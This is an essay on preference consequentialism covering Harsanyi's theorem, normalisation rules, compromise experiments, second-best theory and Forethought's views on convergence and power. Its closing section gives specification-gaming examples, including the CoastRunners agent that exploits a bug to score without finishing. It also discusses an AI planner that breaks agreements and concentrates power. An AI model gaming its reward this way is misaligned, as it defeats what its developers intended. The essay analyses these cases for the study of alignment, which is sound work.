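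Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, names Arrow and Rawls among the critics who thought that utilities measured by the risks people would take merely express their attitudes to gambling. A preference consequentialist is less exposed to this objection than a hedonist, because she wants to satisfy preferences and has no separate quantity of welfare to measure. But she must accept that the strength of someone's preference for one thing over another consists in the risks they would take to get it, even though a timid traveller and a bold one might care equally about seeing Cardiff and accept very different odds.

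### Fairness and incomplete preferences

The first premise is false of real people, who do not always choose between gambles as expected utility theory requires. Harsanyi mentions love of danger as one cause, and appeals instead to the preferences people would have under ideal conditions. This is a version of the informed-preference account and has all the same difficulties.

Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob need a kidney equally badly and only one is available. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. The independence axiom implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than simply giving it to Ann. Most people think the coin toss is better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. Diamond concluded that the independence axiom may be reasonable for one person's choices but not for a society's.

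One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Bob dies after losing a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Bob dies because nobody considered him", and if Bob minds the second more, his utilities already reflect the difference. This works when people care about being treated fairly. If neither Ann nor Bob cares, a preference consequentialist has to say that the coin makes things no better, and someone who still thinks it does is relying on a value that doesn't come from Ann's or Bob's preferences. Another difficulty is that once Ann wins the toss, giving her the kidney for certain is an option again. If tossing a coin was better than that before, it is hard to say why we shouldn't toss again.

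Both premises require completeness, which is doubtful for comparisons between whole lives or whole worlds. Suppose Bob prefers world X to world Y by 0.5 on a common scale. Ann prefers Y, but she has no view on a wide range of gambles involving the two, so we can say only that the strength of her preference is between 0.2 and 0.9. The total then favours X by 0.3 at one end of her range and Y by 0.4 at the other. We can either leave the two worlds unranked or pick a figure on Ann's behalf. With a million people like Ann, the range for the total could be up to 700,000 units wide. That may not matter when one world is much better than another for nearly everyone, but for closer comparisons, much of a complete ranking would depend on made-up figures.

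### When people disagree about the facts

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler give an example in which this assumption fails. Two men are considering a duel, and each is 90% sure that he will win. If each has a utility of 0 for calling it off, 1 for winning and −5 for losing, then each man's expected utility from fighting is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. Both prefer to fight, so unanimity requires the aggregate to rank fighting above calling it off. But the two utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so an aggregate that weights the men equally ranks fighting lower, whatever probabilities it uses. If it used one man's probabilities, it would rank fighting higher only if it also gave him more than eleven times the other's weight.

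In 1995 Mongin proved that the problem is general. If people differ enough in both their beliefs and their utilities, an aggregate that satisfies expected utility theory and respects every unanimous preference must take both its beliefs and its utilities from a single person. Gilboa and his co-authors respond by requiring the aggregate to respect unanimous preferences only when people agree on the probabilities. According to Greaves, Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont likewise argue that people are sovereign about their tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. This suits an informed-preference theorist, who would correct the duellists' beliefs before counting their preferences. If the duellists are evenly matched, each man's expected utility from fighting is really −2, and neither would want to fight if he knew that.

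Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell examined the other option, in which a machine serves people with different beliefs and each person judges the arrangement by her own. They found that if no one could do better by her own beliefs without someone else doing worse by theirs, the machine must give more weight over time to the people whose beliefs better predicted what it observes. Suppose the machine starts out weighting Alice and Bob equally, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, and Bob thinks 30%. Alice's weight becomes three times Bob's if it rains, and Bob's becomes seven times Alice's if it stays dry. Both find this attractive in advance because each expects to be right, just as each duellist expects to win. But the preferences of whoever predicted the weather less well then count for less, which is hard to justify if the aim is to satisfy everyone's preferences equally. Pitis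 adds that such bargains are socially worse than they need to be when the machine knows more than the people it serves.

People can also agree about the facts but differ in how much they care about the future. In Pitis's example, a system adds up two objectives. Play is worth 0.5 a day but loses half its value with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 a day and loses only a tenth. Working every day is worth 3.00 in total, but playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20, so the system plays today. The next day it makes the same calculation and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is worth 1.00, the worst of the three plans. Pitis proves that when discount rates can vary freely, an aggregate can avoid this kind of inconsistency only if what it values today depends on what has already happened. For example, a household robot serving a patient wife and an impatient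 husband would have to remember how much the husband has already had.

### The scale decides

The formula can't rank worlds until someone puts the utilities on a common scale. One popular method is *range normalisation*, which gives each person's worst option 0 and her best option 1, so that nobody gains influence by having a longer scale. For the 51 people who scored A, B and C at 10, 6 and 7, the new values are 1, 0 and 0.25. For the 40 they are 0, 1 and 0.2, and for the other nine they are 0, 0.9 and 1. *Variance normalisation*, which has a similar purpose, subtracts each person's average from her scores and divides the results by their standard deviation, so that everyone's scores are equally spread out.

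| Scale | A | B | C | Best world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 510 | 787 | 527 | B |
| Range from 0 to 1 | 51 | 48.1 | 29.75 | A |
| Equal variance | 20.3 | 10.9 | −31.2 | A |

Nobody's preferences have changed, even between gambles. On the original scales, moving from A to B lowered the scores of the 51 people by 4 units each and raised the scores of the 40 people by 10 each, but range normalisation rescales both the loss and the gain to 1.

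People who favour these methods usually argue that fairness requires giving each person an equal say. That may be a good principle for a vote, but using it to find out which world best satisfies preferences assumes that everyone has equally much at stake, which is often false. It gives someone choosing between torment and a dream come true the same weight as someone choosing between two brands of tea.

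The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a dreadful world D, which the 51 people score at 0 and the others score somewhere between their own best and worst. The 51 people's range now runs from 0 to 10, so their values for A, B and C become 1, 0.6 and 0.7. B's total rises to 78.7 while A's stays at 51, so B is the best world again, although nobody would choose D. If the list had to include every possible world, this problem would shrink, but the result would then depend on the best and worst worlds each person could imagine.

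The alternative is to judge how much people really have at stake. Harsanyi points out that we do this all the time, for example when deciding which friend would enjoy a spare concert ticket most. He distinguishes comparing *differences* in utility, such as how much more one friend would gain from the concert than another, from comparing *levels*, such as which friend is better off to begin with. Adding utilities requires us to compare only differences, while a rule that favours the worst-off person requires us to compare only levels.

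Harsanyi thought such comparisons are possible because people's tastes differ for reasons we could in principle understand, namely their genes, education and experience. If we knew the psychological laws connecting these causes to preferences, the same laws would apply to everyone, and we could work out what an outcome would be worth to a person with any given background. We know very little about those laws, so our estimates will often be wrong, especially about people from distant cultures. But an estimate can be wrong only if there is a correct answer, and Harsanyi thought that economists such as Lionel Robbins had exaggerated the difficulty. He acknowledged, though, that if some people claim to love a form of abstract art that he cannot enjoy however hard he tries, he might be unable to tell whether they enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves.

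Ng proposes a more direct method in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. It uses Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. If one increment counts the same for everybody, we can in principle compare people's happiness by counting increments. This measures happiness rather than preference, so it is of limited use to a theorist who wants to count Ana's preference to stay out of the experience machine. Greaves also discusses a similar proposal, to count distinct states of pleasure, and doubts that the number of states between two experiences measures how much the difference matters. Someone with a fine palate might notice twenty steps between a poor wine and a good one without caring much about either.

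In a forum comment, Nebel explains John Broome's view that when we judge whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are also determining how the two benefits compare. The weights are then automatically equal. But then the comparison can no longer guide the judgement. Someone who doesn't know whether Ann's apple matters more than Bob's strawberry can't find out by adding up numbers, because she can assign those numbers only after deciding which matters more.

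Economists often use money as the common unit, asking how much a change is worth to each person. But a dollar matters less to a rich person, who will pay more for the same benefit, so adding up dollars favours the rich. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey show how to justify using the median instead of the mean without comparing strengths of preference. They apply the unanimity condition to choices, so that if everyone would choose one policy more often than another, society must do so too. Suppose a change in prices is worth $100 to one consumer and costs two others $5 each. The mean is a gain of $30, and the median is a loss of $5. Like median grades, this measure ignores the size of the one gain. It also violates Harsanyi's unanimity condition for preferences.

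### Is the sum the right function?

Adding up utilities faces a problem even if everyone agrees on a common scale. Robert Nozick objected that it would have us sacrifice everything to a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more from whatever we give it than we lose by giving it up. If a loaf of bread is worth 1 unit to each of us and 1,000 to the monster, the monster should get all the bread until another loaf would be worth less to it than to us. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to be super-beneficiaries, a less fanciful version of the monster. Range normalisation avoids the problem by making everyone's scale the same length, but for the same reason it would give no extra weight to a person's extraordinary pain.

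The sum is also indifferent to how people share a given total. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a forum post that is sympathetic to the theorem, notes that 1 unit each for two people counts the same as 2 for one and 0 for the other. Consider a choice between 2 units for everyone and a world in which half the people have 3 and the rest have 1. The average is 2 in both, so a sum ranks them as equal. Several other rules favour the equal world:

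- *Prioritarianism* gives more weight to a gain the worse off the person who receives it. One version adds up the square roots of people's utilities. For each pair of people, the equal world gives √2 + √2 = 2.83, and the unequal one gives √3 + √1 = 2.73.
- The *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's utilities. Here 2 × 2 = 4 beats 3 × 1 = 3.
- *Maximin* looks only at the worst-off person, who has 2 in the equal world and 1 in the other.

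We can see how strongly each rule favours equality by raising the better-off half above 3 until the rule ranks the unequal world higher.

| Rule | The unequal world wins when the better-off half have |
|---|---|
| Sum | more than 3 |
| Sum of square roots | more than 3.34 |
| Nash product | more than 4 |
| Maximin | never |

Maximin is hard to accept as a general rule because it ranks a world in which a million people have 1.01 each above one in which a single person has 1 and everybody else has 1,000. The other rules avoid that extreme, but Harsanyi's theorem implies that they must break one of his premises. Suppose Ann and Bob can either have a certain 1.9 each or toss a coin to decide who gets 3 and who gets 1. The coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 2, so both prefer it. Yet either result of the toss is worse than 1.9 each according to the sum of square roots (2.73 against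 2.76), the product (3 against 3.61) and maximin (1 against 1.9). A prioritarian who judges gambles by their outcomes therefore has to refuse one that both Ann and Bob want.

She could instead apply her rule to Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, which are both 2 if they toss the coin. Then she agrees with Ann and Bob in preferring the coin toss to 1.9 each. But she knows that she will regard either result of the toss as worse than 1.9 each, so her preference violates the second premise.

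Critics of the theorem say that unanimity before the toss deserves little respect because it rests on ignorance. If Ann and Bob knew how the coin would fall, one of them would object. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that several philosophers accept unanimity when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are risky. The duellists' case gives this some support, but the duellists had the odds wrong, whereas Ann and Bob know the odds and still want to toss. Ignorance of who will lose can't by itself discredit an agreement, since nearly every worthwhile policy, vaccination included, leaves some unlucky person who would have objected had she known. Rejecting a gamble that everyone understands and wants is a serious problem for a theory meant to give people what they prefer. It is less serious for someone who cares about equality for its own sake, since she never claimed that only preferences matter.

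One large advantage of the Nash product over the sum is that it doesn't require a common unit. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 100, every product becomes 100 times larger and the ranking stays the same. But the Nash product does require a zero for each person, usually the utility she would have if nobody reached an agreement. For the 100 people, if a score of 0 is everyone's zero, A's product is 0 because 49 people score it at 0, and B beats C. If each person's zero is her worst world, the products for both A and B are 0, and C wins because it is nobody's worst. An arbitrary zero can therefore change the answer as easily as an arbitrary unit can under the sum. Prioritarian rules depend on both the unit and the zero.

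### What people choose when sums and products disagree

Philosophers have mostly argued about these rules by inventing cases and reporting their own intuitions. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, generated cases by computer and asked other people. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted their opinion on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. Each proposal would, for example, shorten people's wait for an appointment, lengthen their lives or lower the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario, the savings per visit were as follows:

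| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum and the third has the largest product. Participants had to say which was "the best compromise". Some saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart, a three-dimensional chart, or both. In the bar chart, the proposal with the largest sum covers the largest area, and in the three-dimensional chart, the one with the largest product fills the largest volume. In each of the four conditions, Moore and colleagues had 102 participants and collected 216 answers to scenarios where different proposals have the largest sum and the largest product, and 132 to scenarios where the same proposal has both.

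| Answer chosen | Numbers only | With charts (three conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| The product's, when the rules disagree | 54% | 67% to 76% |
| The sum's, when the rules disagree | 17% | 11% to 18% |
| The shared answer, when the rules agree | 42% | 64% to 76% |

Guessing would produce 33% in every row. The volume chart can't have produced the preference for the product, because that preference was as strong as in any other group among people who saw only the bar chart, which was designed to make the sum easy to see. Participants also sided with the product when it disagreed with maximin, and when it disagreed with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty. But when both rules favoured the same answer, people who saw only numbers chose it just 42% of the time, which suggests that many of them found the task confusing.

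The experiment is good evidence that people dislike lopsided compromises. It is weaker evidence against adding up utilities, because the quantities were dollars, days, minutes and years, not utilities. Saving the first $51 on a medical visit probably matters more to someone than saving the next $50. If utility rises with the logarithm of the amount saved, then adding up utilities gives the same ranking as multiplying the dollar amounts, a mathematical point that Moore and colleagues also make. A participant who chose the third proposal may therefore have been a utilitarian. The question also asked for the best compromise, and someone can think an even split is the fairest settlement between rival groups without thinking it leads to the best world. All the participants were adults in the United States.

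Moore and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When the rules disagreed, its answers favoured the product even more than people's did. When the rules agreed, it did no better than chance in most conditions of the main set of scenarios, so its tendency to favour the product probably doesn't reflect a stable view about compromise.

They also checked how often the two rules disagreed in existing collections of moral and social judgements. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists the values for and against an action, and in 89 of 12,600 (about 0.7%) from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers turned the judgements into numbers. When they drew outcomes at random between 1 and 101, the rules disagreed 17% of the time.

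## If we knew which world was best, how should we try to reach it?

Suppose everyone agreed on how to rank worlds. If the right act is the one with the best consequences, this ranking gives us a standard of rightness, which determines which acts are right. We would still need a decision procedure, which is a way for an agent to choose what to do. An agent who tries to calculate the best act every time may bring about a worse world than one who follows simple rules.

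### When aiming at the best makes things worse

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes a tennis player who plays badly because he is obsessed with winning. His coach tells him to think about the game instead, and he starts to win. Railton gives several reasons why a consequentialist might likewise do less good by trying to calculate the best outcome in every decision. In an emergency there is no time to calculate. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will talk himself out of it. And anyone who first works out how long to deliberate must decide how long to spend on that, and so on without end. Railton therefore recommends being a *sophisticated consequentialist*, who is committed to bringing about as much good as possible but not to any particular way of deciding.

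Suppose Mara has promised to drive her neighbour Tom to the hospital on Saturday. That morning a friend asks for help moving house, and Mara estimates that breaking her promise to help the friend would satisfy people's preferences slightly better overall, even after counting Tom's loss of trust in her.

| View | If Mara's estimate is correct | How she should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Direct act consequentialism | Breaking the promise is right | Estimate the consequences every time |
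| Rule consequentialism | Keeping it is right, because a general rule of keeping promises does more good than the alternatives | Usually by following the rule |
| Indirect act consequentialism (Railton's view) | Breaking the promise is right | By whatever habits have the best results, probably including a firm habit of keeping promises |

Railton can consistently praise a habit that sometimes leads Mara to do the wrong thing. Suppose that over her life she thinks she should break 100 promises. In 20 cases she is right, and breaking the promise would gain 5 units. In the other 80 she has overlooked something or is making excuses, and breaking it would lose 3. If she breaks all 100, she gains 100 units and loses 240. Unless she can tell the 20 from the 80, she does better to keep every promise, although 20 of those acts will be wrong. Railton notes that the size of the gains matters as well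 as how often she is right. If each of the 20 gains were 15 units, breaking all 100 promises would produce a net gain, even though she would usually be mistaken.

R. M. Hare drew a similar distinction between two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles that their upbringing has made second nature. At the critical level, they work out which principles to instil and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses who, unlike Mara, could do all his thinking at the critical level.

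Rule consequentialists approve of Mara's habit but also say that keeping the promise is right. Railton objects that the best rules for everyone to accept may be disastrous when nobody else accepts them. Even if the world would go best if everyone accepted a rule against carrying weapons, someone surrounded by armed gangs should be allowed to carry one. Brad Hooker has since answered this kind of objection by including a rule that requires people to prevent disasters. This helps, but the more exceptions the rules contain, the closer the theory comes to judging each act by its consequences.

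Indirect act consequentialism also has a drawback. In Railton's example, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife Linda, who is feeling low, although he knows that the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly but has the right character, because a man less devoted to his wife would probably do less good over his life. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply that such a marriage is still troubling, because although Juan may never think about the general good when he is with Linda, he would seek a different sort of life if he came to believe that theirs was not morally defensible. Railton accepts that condition and thinks that a good marriage can survive it. They disagree about what love requires, but this doesn't undermine Railton's point that a standard for judging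 acts need not be a method for choosing them.

### Why the second best may not resemble the best

Knowing which world is best may not tell us which changes to make now. Suppose a product costs \$2 a unit to make, and each unit causes \$4 worth of harm through pollution. Buyers would take 12 units if the product were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. A single firm makes the product, and the government doesn't tax the pollution. The firm maximises its profit by selling 5 units at \$7. Assume for simplicity that a dollar counts the same for everyone. Buyers gain \$12.50, the firm gains \$25 and the neighbours lose \$20, for a net gain of \$17.50. The government could break up the firm so that competition brings the price down to cost, impose a tax of \$4 a unit, or do both.

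| Total gain | One firm | Competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| No pollution tax | $17.50 | $10 |
| Pollution tax | $13.50 | $18 |

The best world has both competition and the tax, but either reform alone makes things worse. Without the tax, competition doubles both output and pollution. The monopoly already produces too little, and the tax alone would make it produce even less. A government that can't introduce the tax should therefore leave the monopoly alone.

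In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this result, called the theory of second best. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the proof. Let *F* be the value we want to maximise, which depends on the quantities of *n* goods, and let *G* = 0 describe the limits on producing them together. At the best point, every good *i* satisfies

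*F*ᵢ / *F*ₙ = *G*ᵢ / *G*ₙ,

where *F*ᵢ is the extra value from a little more of good *i*, and *G*ᵢ is the extra demand it places on production. The left side is the rate at which people could swap good *i* for good *n* without gaining or losing. The right side is the rate at which producers can make one instead of the other. If the two rates differed, changing what we produce would make people better off.

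Suppose something prevents the rates from being equal for the first good, so that *F*₁ / *F*ₙ = *k* × *G*₁ / *G*ₙ, with *k* different from 1. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that at the best point still available, the rates for the other goods should generally differ too. The exceptions require the functions to be separable, which roughly means that the goods don't interact in ways that matter here. Separability is unlikely in an economy with thousands of products.

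Political philosophers usually illustrate the theory with simpler cases. In Amartya Sen's example, a person likes red wine best but would prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red. In Robert Goodin's, a buyer wants a new silver Rolls-Royce but, if he can't have one, would rather have a year-old black Mercedes than a new silver Ford. Wiens points out that the theorem is more surprising than these examples because it covers cases in which small changes make only small differences to value, where coming close to the ideal seems safe. He also stresses that only certain kinds of obstacle have this effect, so it is a mistake to cite the theorem whenever an ideal is out of reach.

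The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a reply on his blog. If we describe worlds by the things that are valuable in themselves, and more of each is always better, then perhaps the best achievable world is the closest to the ideal after all. A preference consequentialist could describe each world by how well it satisfies each person. But suppose the ideal gives Ann and Bob 10 units of satisfaction each, while one of the two achievable worlds gives them 10 and 4, and the other gives them 7 and 8. The first matches the ideal for Ann, but the second has the larger total. We can't say which is closer to the ideal until we decide how to combine Ann's satisfaction with Bob's. Once we have decided that, we can compare the two worlds without mentioning the ideal.

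Partial knowledge can be as harmful as partial reform. *The Epistemology of Second Best* argues that more information, even if it is free, won't necessarily improve our decisions unless it gives us full knowledge. An official who learned that the monopoly was overcharging, but not that its product caused pollution, would do worse than if she knew nothing, because she would break up the monopoly and reduce the total from \$17.50 to \$10.

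### A nearby improvement or a distant ideal?

Sen concludes in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we should compare the options we actually have. We don't need to know that Everest is the highest mountain to compare the heights of two other mountains, and knowing it wouldn't help. Similarly, people can agree that ending a famine would be an improvement without agreeing on what a perfect society looks like.

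This is good advice for choosing between two final results, but a step can also matter because of where it leads. Gerald Gaus calls the resulting dilemma "The Choice" and restates it in Gaus (2018) with a model from Scott Page. Four parts of an economy (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs) can each be run by market, bureaucracy or democratic vote, which gives 81 possible societies. A democratic socialist's ideal, worth 100, uses votes for everything except private goods, which it leaves to the market. Her own society, worth 50, uses a bureaucracy for public goods and markets for the rest. Putting public goods to a vote would make it more like the ideal, but the rich might control the voting while incomes remain unequal, so she values that society at 40. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes would lead away from self-government, but she values the result at 60 because incomes would be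 fairer.

Gaus scores societies by how just they are, but the problem has the same structure if the scores measure preference satisfaction. Drawing on Stuart Kauffman's NK model from biology, he argues that the dilemma is almost certain to arise when a society has many parts that interact strongly. Improving one part always improves the whole if no part affects any other. But when every part affects every other, we can't infer anything about a society's value from the value of one that differs in a single part. As evidence that real institutions are like this, Gaus cites fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that changing a single rule can lead to very different outcomes.

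Spending time at 40 would be worth it if the ideal lasted, since twenty years at 40 followed by eighty at 100 average 88, well above a century at 60. But Gaus mainly worries that we know least about the societies that differ most from our own. As we get closer to the ideal, we will almost certainly revise our view of it, and may find that we have already passed something better.

Suppose the society can settle for 60, or attempt the ideal, which is worth 100 if it gets there but leaves it at 20 if it fails on the way. If *p* is the chance of success, the attempt has an expected value of

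100*p* + 20(1 − *p*),

which is more than 60 only if *p* is greater than 1/2. Doubts about the ideal itself raise the bar. If there is a 60% chance that the ideal is worth 100 and a 40% chance that it will turn out to be worth only 40, its expected value is 76, and the attempt pays only if the chance of success is above about 71%. None of this rules out ideals as goals. *Assessing Ideal Theories* argues that they can still be appropriate targets for reform, though the theory of second best affects how we should choose them.

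People also have preferences about how a world is reached and who chooses the route. On the preference account, these affect how good the world is, because a world includes its history and not just its final state. Two revolutions that end with identical institutions can therefore differ in value if people voted for one and a general imposed the other. If people's objection to being forced into the ideal counts for 15 units, success is worth 85 instead of 100 and failure is worth 5, so the attempt is now justified only if its chance of success exceeds 69%. But someone who thinks people have a right to decide even when they don't care about deciding is relying on a value other than preference satisfaction.

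### Would people come to want the same future?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to a world with AI systems far more capable than people, published *Convergence and Compromise* in 2025. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the possible value, and examines whether people in such a world would reach one of them.

People might reach the best world by converging on the correct moral view and acting on it. They already agree widely about the value of health, wealth and freedom, but this is weak evidence that their moral views will converge, because those things are useful for almost any purpose. Hedonists and preference theorists both want to cure diseases, but with much more power over their surroundings, hedonists might try to create lives of undifferentiated bliss, in which people hardly prefer anything. Forethought compares this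 to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. They will still be close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles.

Past moral progress is also limited evidence. People who grew up with modern values will naturally judge that history has moved in the right direction. Some of the progress happened because mistreated groups organised and protested, but chickens can't do that, and people could design digital minds that never complained.

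AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people would still have to want the advice. Forethought gives the example of someone who buys his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that, after years of moral reflection, he would spend the money on strangers. If there is an objective moral truth, it may seem so strange that people ignore it or prefer not to learn it. If there isn't one, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach exactly the same view.

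This is less of a problem for a preference consequentialist than for someone with a more specific ideal. She doesn't need Ana and Ben to agree about the experience machine, because the best world can give each of them what they want. But she needs people with power to care about satisfying other people's preferences. Some hope that wealth will make them care, since anyone who has everything she wants for herself can afford to be generous. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires, who have about \$16 trillion between them, could spend \$800 billion a year without reducing their capital, and that they give away about \$50 billion, or 6% of that. It considers this only weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people more generous.

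### Compromise, trade and threats

Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people with different values. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies within reach. One group cares only about ours, and another values all of them equally. If the first group takes our galaxy and the second takes the rest, the first gets everything it wants and the second gets 99.9%. Groups can also look for hybrid goods. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

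Such bargains work badly between groups that want as much as possible of the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, although the two groups' values look more alike. A majority could also ban what a minority most values instead of trading with that minority.

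Trade also weights people's preferences by what they own. Someone with nothing to offer gets nothing, however strong her preferences, and hens benefit only if somebody buys their freedom. Forethought acknowledges that the result of any bargain depends on each side's power and on what would happen without an agreement. So a world that everyone accepts after trading can still be far from the one that best satisfies preferences. Redistributing resources before trading starts would help, but someone would need the power to do it.

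Threats can make bargaining worse than no contact. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many unless he pays her. Suppose people spend 98% of resources on good things and 2% on carrying out threats. If each per cent spent on good things produces 1 unit of good, and each per cent spent on threats does 50 units of harm, the total is 98 units of good and 100 of harm, so the future is worse than nothing. The ratio of 50 to 1 is invented, and Forethought says it has not looked deeply into threats. But anyone who thinks severe suffering outweighs ordinary pleasures many times over has reason to make preventing threats a condition of any such bargain.

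### Stopping somewhere safe

If we can't be sure which world is best, we might first aim for a position from which we can choose well. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and people debate what the best society would be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill generalises this to *viatopia*, an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life.

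MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. He thinks piecemeal engineering isn't enough when advanced AI raises many huge problems at once, because people need some way to decide which come first. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, the ability to coordinate and trade, and decision-making that tends to favor better arguments.

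Waiting can be valuable. In the earlier example, attempting the ideal with an even chance of success was worth 60, the same as settling. If the society could find out in advance whether the attempt would succeed, it would go ahead half the time and reach 100, and otherwise stay at 60, for an average of 80. But while the option stays open, somebody might attempt the ideal too early. If the chance that this happens and leaves everyone at 20 is more than one in three, the society should close off the option and settle for 60.

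Waiting has other drawbacks. People who die during the reflection miss any cures that faster progress might have brought, and their preferences count as much as anyone's. Preventing anyone from doing something irreversible would also require a powerful authority, which could become impossible to remove. The items on MacAskill's list also interact. Better technology makes a society safer if its members can coordinate, but may make it more dangerous if they can't, so we can't assume that a society with most of the list is nearly a viatopia.

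Reflection can change people's preferences too, so the debate might end with everyone endorsing a world that their earlier selves would have hated. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI to work out what people would want after such reflection, has the same problem. MacAskill's proposal is most convincing as a reason to avoid irreversible choices where delay would do little harm, such as dividing up distant galaxies. It gives much less guidance about urgent choices, such as how quickly to develop new medicines.

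### One planner or many agents?

A single AI system could perhaps take charge of the whole route, which would have some advantages. In the pollution example, the government had to make two changes together because either alone was harmful. If separate agencies each controlled one change and judged it by its immediate effects, they would never get from \$17.50 to \$18, but a single planner could make both changes at once. The AI system would also be closer to Hare's archangel than any person is, since it could calculate quickly and would not be too timid to ask for a raise.

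But planning a whole society may be beyond any computer. If a society had 40 parts and three ways to run each, there would be about 12 billion billion arrangements, and checking a billion a second would take about 385 years. A planner could use shortcuts if the parts interacted only weakly. If every part affected every other, no shortcut would be guaranteed to find the best arrangement. Decentralised agents can't search every arrangement either, but they don't have to report everything they know to one place. Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy relies on is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, and that prices let them use it without a planner collecting it. Market prices still leave out the harm from pollution unless somebody makes polluters pay for it, and markets give more weight to the preferences of the rich.

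Having many agents also means more people are looking for improvements. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) summarises Gaus's view that diverse societies can see more of the possible alternatives than uniform ones, but disagree more about what to look for. A single planner avoids this disagreement by fixing the goal, which helps only if the goal is right.

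Incentives are a problem for both planners and markets. If a planner allocates things according to what people say they want, people have a reason to exaggerate, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that changing the voting rule won't fully solve this. A market discourages exaggeration because people have to pay for what they say they want. But competing agents may feel forced to do things that none of them wants, such as cutting back on safety because their rivals have. Forethought lists as one danger a future that results from evolutionary pressures rather than anyone's choice.

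The main objection to a single planner is that it concentrates power. Forethought says that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right values. It disagrees with some readers of drafts of *Convergence and Compromise*, who thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and bringing it about. If the planner has the wrong goal, or combines preferences by a bad rule, nobody outside it can correct the mistake. When many agents hold power, one agent's mistake does less damage, and others can see it and do something different.

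Someone who expects no agreement on values might decide to seize as much power as she can. Forethought replies that a person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would gain only about a millionth of the value she could achieve by controlling everything. If people's values do tend to converge, she could do as much good by raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000, assuming that a future in which we survive achieves a tenth of its potential. This argument is good for most people but much weaker for the head of a government or a large AI company, who starts with far more than a billionth. Such people may not be discouraged by the arithmetic, so other people's power has to limit their ambitions.

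A planner powerful enough to ignore everyone else also has trouble making promises. If people know it will break an agreement whenever its calculations favour doing so, they can't rely on it, and the trades that Forethought hopes for won't happen. Its speed doesn't solve this, because people will still expect it to break agreements. So even a planner whose standard of rightness is the best satisfaction of preferences may need to bind itself to rules it can't abandon, and to leave other people enough power to enforce them.

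## Why is this target hard to specify for a machine?

Even a planner that keeps its promises needs a goal in a form a machine can act on. Developers can write the goal down, have the machine infer it from what people do, or describe a procedure for working it out. Today's language models can often guess what a vague goal means, but developers train them with numerical rewards, and those rewards have to measure the right thing.

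### What a written objective leaves out

Suppose a delivery company programs its vans to maximise parcels delivered per hour. At 40 kilometres an hour, a van delivers 8 parcels and does 1 unit of harm to other road users. At 60 it delivers 12 and does 3 units of harm, and at 100 it delivers 20 and does 40. If each parcel is worth 1 unit, the best speed is 60, with a net gain of 9. A van that can't go faster than 60 will drive at that speed, even though its objective doesn't include harm. A van that can reach 100 will drive at 100, for a net loss of 20, so the same objective leads to a worse result when the van is more capable.

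*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The system never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

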